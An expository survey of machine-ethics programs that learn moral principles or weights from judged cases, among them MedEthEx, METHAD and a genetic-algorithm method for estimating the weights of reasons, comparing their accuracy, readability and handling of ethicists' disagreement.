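The program most similar to MedEthEx is probably the adviser in *A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents Based on C4.5 Decision Tree* by Azad-Manjiri (2014). Both are for health workers and use Beauchamp and Childress's principles. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, Azad-Manjiri's program learns from expert ethicists' judgments on a variety of biomedical cases. C4.5 is an algorithm by Ross Quinlan, who also co-developed FOIL. It builds a tree of questions, starting with the one that best separates the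 verdicts and choosing the next question on each branch in the same way. In the abstract, Azad-Manjiri says that the program is "able to learn ethic well" but doesn't give the number of cases or a score.

MedEthEx's four training cases show how a decision tree could go wrong. Asking whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous separates the religious refusal from the other three cases. So does asking whether the treatment would prevent severe harm, since it would do so only in the religious refusal. A simple tree learner scores questions only by how well they separate the verdicts, so it would score these two equally.

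If the tree starts with autonomy, it produces exactly the principle that MedEthEx learned. If it starts with severe harm, it advises the doctor to accept every refusal when the harm is severe, even if the refusal rests on a false belief. This second tree also fits all four training cases, but it gives the wrong advice in seven of the 18 possible cases. C4.5's refinements might avoid the mistake here, but the method doesn't require greater harm to count more strongly in favour of trying again, as MedEthEx's lower bounds do. The irrational fear case, which MedEthEx did not need, would also rule out the second tree, since the harm in that case is severe and the doctor should try again.

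*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) also uses ILP, but applies it to customer-service chatbots. It combines ILP with answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose rules allow exceptions. The program starts with a few handwritten rules, for example that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then types in customers' requests and the chatbot's answers, and marks each answer as ethical or unethical. The program converts the sentences into logic, and ILED, an existing ILP tool, revises the rules as each case arrives.

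In their worked example, the chatbot first claims, without evidence, that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks the answer as unethical. ILED's first rule is that every answer is unethical. The second answer is supported by evidence and is acceptable, so ILED narrows the rule to answers without evidence. In the third answer, the chatbot tells a customer that she will become fat without the product, which exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth answer exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. ILED now has two rules: an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief.

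None of the example's six cases involves a false belief without emotional exploitation, so they cannot show whether a false belief is enough by itself. MedEthEx's training cases likewise could not show whether harm is enough without a lost benefit. Each feature is either present or absent, and the program judges one answer at a time. It does not compare two actions that each violate some duty, which was the problem MedEthEx was built to solve. Dyoub and colleagues ran ILED on a small set of examples, did not report its accuracy, and left testing in real conversations for later.

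### Similarity and precedent

The philosopher Marcello Guarini used judged cases to examine whether moral judgment needs principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, argues that it does not, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people could judge cases without principles. Guarini tested this idea in a 2006 article, published in the same issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as the Andersons' and Armen's article on MedEthEx.

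His network classifies descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die as permissible or impermissible. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons until its answers match the given verdicts. The trained network gives plausible verdicts on new cases without anyone first writing down a principle. Its internal representations of similar cases are close together, but it cannot output reasons for its verdicts.

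Guarini did not take this to show that particularism is right, and in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he uses such networks to question Dancy's suggestion. He argues that short standards, each stating that some feature counts for or against an action, can describe how cases resemble one another. He also considered how people revise a verdict by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. MedEthEx's irrational fear and religious refusal cases are such a pair, since they differ only in autonomy. A person who can name the feature that changes the verdict can use it to criticise other verdicts, but Guarini's network cannot do this.

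Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty model their approach on common law, in which judges build up the law by deciding particular cases. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), each decision records the facts, the outcome and the reason for it. In making the decision, the judge ranks that reason above any opposing reasons in the case. Later judges may decide as they like, as long as they do not reverse an existing ranking. The system learns a set of priorities among reasons one case at a time, and different people can contribute to that set.

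Asking ethicists for their reasons could have settled the two cases that MedEthEx's training left open. Suppose an ethicist says that the doctor should talk to the cancer patient again because treatment would prevent harm. Preventing harm then outranks a refusal that is not fully autonomous, so the doctor should also talk again to a patient who would suffer harm but lose no benefit. If the ethicist instead gives the harm and the lost benefit together as the reason, the question stays open until someone judges a case with harm but no lost benefit. MedEthEx records only the verdict, so it has no information about the ethicist's reason and defaults to the one that constrains the fewest duties.

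### A clinical adviser with learned weights

The advisory program METHAD uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, as MedEthEx does, but covers many more clinical dilemmas. Meier and colleagues built it as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which people chose the meaning of every node. Some of its 21 nodes stand for facts about the patient, such as whether she is an adult, and others stand for principles such as autonomy. The nodes are linked by 54 weighted connections. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The steps repeat until the values settle. The output ranges from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

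A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It starts with a pool of guesses, keeps those that best match the verdicts, combines them, and occasionally makes a random change. It was trained on 69 cases, mostly from published casebooks. Meier and colleagues decided against using court judgments, because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys, because they cannot include enough detail about each patient. Where a casebook gave no answer, the team's own ethicists entered the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach.

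To test the program, they trained it on two thirds of the cases and compared its advice with the verdicts on the remaining third. They did this with three different splits, training ten models on each. The table gives average agreement, counting any output of at least 0.5 as approval of the treatment:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
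| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The figures for individual case types are uncertain because each split tested only three or four refusals and one mental health case. The overall result is respectable for so few examples, but the program's answer still differed from the ethicists' in one new case in four.

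At first, METHAD's outputs were much too favourable to treating competent patients against their will, at 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the verdicts. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) explains that patients usually want treatment that is highly beneficial and carries little risk, so autonomy and benefit favoured the same decision in most training cases. There were too few refusals for the program to learn that autonomy should prevail when the two conflict. METHAD did well on refusals only after the team added variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

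MedEthEx avoided this problem because its training cases came from a dilemma in which respecting autonomy always conflicts with preventing harm, benefiting the patient or both. A collection of ordinary hospital cases would contain many in which all the duties agree, and a program can learn little from those about which duty is stronger. It may therefore learn more about priorities from four cases with a conflict than from dozens without one.

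### Estimating the weights of reasons

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) also use a genetic algorithm, but start from a more detailed theory of how reasons interact. A reason counts for or against an option and has a default weight. Other facts can increase, reduce or cancel that weight. The program then adds up the adjusted weights of the reasons for each option, subtracts the weights of the reasons against it, and permits the option or options with the highest total.

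In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise (weight 2) and your own pleasure (2) favour eating it. Your niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but her earlier theft of a toy (3) counts against rewarding her. She regrets the theft, which lowers the weight of that reason to 1, and your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels the promise as a reason. With the simplest formula, giving her the cake scores 3 + 2 – 1 = 4 and eating it scores 2.

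Alcaraz and colleagues' multiplicative formula can handle MedEthEx's dilemma. It divides a reason's weight by one plus the weight of whatever weakens it. If full autonomy weakens the reasons based on harm and benefit with a weight of 3, those reasons fall to a quarter of their usual weight, which reproduces all 18 verdicts. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a model by Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn that puts weights on the same duties of autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence and was later extended to match judges' decisions in medical cases. This is compatible with the failure of fixed weights on MedEthEx's training cases, because that failure depends on the MedEthEx team's scale.

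In a short conference abstract, Alcaraz and colleagues report that their method is at least 95 per cent accurate under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80 per cent accurate when the training data are only a small percentage of all possible cases. They also report that it can handle very noisy and even inconsistent data. The full paper broadly supports these figures, but they mean less than they seem to because no ethicist judged any of the cases.

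The computer generated a random network of considerations with random weights, drew 500 cases from it, and used the model's own formula to determine the right answers. The genetic algorithm, which was not given the weights, estimated them from 200 of the cases and was tested on the other 300. The experiment shows that the method can recover weights when the right answers come from weights, but it cannot show that ethicists' verdicts come from them.

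The program always had 200 training cases, 50 times as many as MedEthEx had. These were still a tiny percentage of the possible cases, because 100 considerations can combine in as many as 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with 50 considerations and well above 80 per cent with 100. The claim of 95 per cent presumably refers to smaller networks. With 50 considerations, Alcaraz and colleagues tested each of four formulas on answers from all four, and only four of the 16 combinations averaged 95 per cent or more.

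The table gives accuracy with 50 considerations when the same formula produced the answers, first with correct training data, then with a 40 per cent chance that a random answer replaced each correct one. The last column is from a separate test in which every consideration had the same weight and the program learned nothing:

| Formula | Correct data | 40% random answers | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
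| Additive | 90.3% | 90.6% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 92.6% | 69.1% |
| First mixed formula | 94.7% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6% | 94.2% | 72.5% |

The most surprising result is in the last column, where equal weights were right in 62 to 73 per cent of cases. A random pick among the five options in each case would be right at most a fifth of the time. Most of the program's accuracy therefore came from information about which considerations count for or against each option. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to learning the weights, but their own figures show a gain of only 22 to 28.

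### Language models

All these methods except Guarini's depend on people to break a case down into reasons or duties, but a language model can take the story as it is. To compare such models with METHAD, Meier discusses a 2023 test in which Vasiliki Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, a case about a woman in labour at 36 weeks who refused a caesarean section that her doctor thought necessary for her and the baby.

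ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. It did well on beneficence and justice, but it confused what the patient wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her wishes to protect only herself would be ethically equivalent to overriding them to protect the baby too. Meier considers this a serious mistake, since a competent patient may refuse treatment when only her own life is at risk. METHAD also got this kind of case wrong at first.

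The test involved one case and a model that is several generations old. Meier accepts that one model's mistakes need not appear in its successors, so the result is weak evidence of how well language models handle such cases in 2026. Two of his other points depend less on the model tested. Developers often restrict chatbots from giving definite ethical advice, and ChatGPT listed considerations without recommending an action. A chatbot's written justification also may not reflect what produced its answer. Meier would like a tool that gives both a precise numerical verdict and a justification in words.

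In a different combination, based on MedEthEx, a language model could read the patient's story and propose the duty levels, a doctor could correct them, and the learned clauses could then produce the advice. The justification would be accurate at least for the last step, because the clauses alone determine the advice once the levels are set. The hard judgments would remain in the first step, so an obvious test would be to describe the same patient in several ways and check whether the model proposes the same levels each time.

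### Readable rules and accuracy

None of these experiments compares rules and weights on the same cases, so they don't establish that rules are easier to read or that weights are more accurate. METHAD's 75 per cent covers seven kinds of dilemma, while MedEthEx's perfect result covers one and relies on its own team's verdicts. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention a military system by Reed and others that weighs principles such as civilian safety and military necessity, and report that rule-based systems trained on human judgments performed as well as human experts. A fair comparison would train an ILP program, a decision tree and a fuzzy cognitive map on the same subset of cases, with the same features, and test all three on the remaining cases.

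Meier and colleagues give two reasons for not using logical rules. Such rules allow only true or false, whereas clinical discussions need finer distinctions, and so many factors interact that the list of rules would become long and convoluted. The first reason applies only partly to MedEthEx, because its clauses use graded duty levels, although its advice is all or nothing. The second is more serious, because MedEthEx already needed four clauses for three duties, and METHAD has 20 inputs.

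Weights can also be inspected, but they don't show directly how a case will be decided. An ethicist can check that METHAD's connection between decision-making capacity and autonomy is positive, but she has to run the case to find out whether autonomy prevails when a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. The mistake about refusals was found this way. A doctor can read MedEthEx's English principle and see at once that it accepts every fully autonomous refusal. For METHAD, one handwritten rule that competent adults may refuse treatment, with the weights used for everything else, might have been safer than extra training cases.

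Dyoub and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that people can also learn from readable rules. In experiments by Stephen Muggleton and others, participants could not work out a relation from the data, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition that an ILP program had learned. It is unclear whether this would work for moral principles, because ethicists usually know the verdicts already. It might work better for doctors, who could use a short principle without consulting the program.

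### When the judges disagree

MedEthEx cannot learn from contradictory verdicts until someone resolves the conflict. Alcaraz and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can use inconsistent data directly. Their results with random answers are impressive, but random mistakes are the easiest kind to overcome, because they have no consistent direction and largely cancel out. Ethicists who give autonomy less weight than their colleagues would differ from them in the same direction in case after case.

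Suppose three of five ethicists think the doctor should try again and two think the doctor should accept the refusal. Alcaraz and colleagues' genetic algorithm scores a set of weights by how many training cases it gets right. If the training set included this case five times, once with each ethicist's verdict, the algorithm would favour weights that match the majority, and those weights would not show that two ethicists disagreed. This is majority voting, which may be a reasonable policy, and other researchers have deliberately built systems that combine many people's moral judgments, but someone should choose it openly. The divided answers in the Andersons' test of GenEth suggest that the choice would often matter.

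A METHAD score near 0.5 marks a borderline case, which Meier and colleagues suggest may need closer examination. But the score doesn't show whether ethicists disagree, whether they are all unsure, or whether the program had too few similar cases to learn from. Canavotto and Horty's approach keeps more information because it records the reason for each decision. A later judge who disagrees has to follow the existing priorities or point to a relevant difference, but this gives the first judge a great deal of influence.

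### Who describes the case

People choose the features in nearly all of these systems. In METHAD, Meier and colleagues chose the 20 inputs based on what clinical ethics committees usually discuss, and the ethicists on their team advised on which nodes to connect. They also entered the values for the training cases. The program's eventual users would enter their own, with the patient if possible. In Dyoub and colleagues' system, the trainer supplies both the facts and the verdict. Alcaraz and colleagues had a computer generate both the structure of each case and the answer, but they suggest that ethicists or other experts could supply the structure in practice.

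Leaving out a feature can do more damage than getting a weight wrong. Meier and colleagues give the example of a version of METHAD that could not record how much a treatment reduces a patient's quality of life. It would learn to recommend any treatment that extends life enough, provided the patient consents, even if the added time would be excruciating. MedEthEx likewise has no separate input for side effects, and further training on its 18 cases could not reveal the omission.

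In Alcaraz and colleagues' artificial cases, a correct list of considerations, all weighted equally, gave the right answer about two thirds of the time before any learning. This suggests that much depends on getting the list right. Real cases may differ, but a team with limited time from ethicists might do better to ask them what is missing from the description of a case before asking which action is right.
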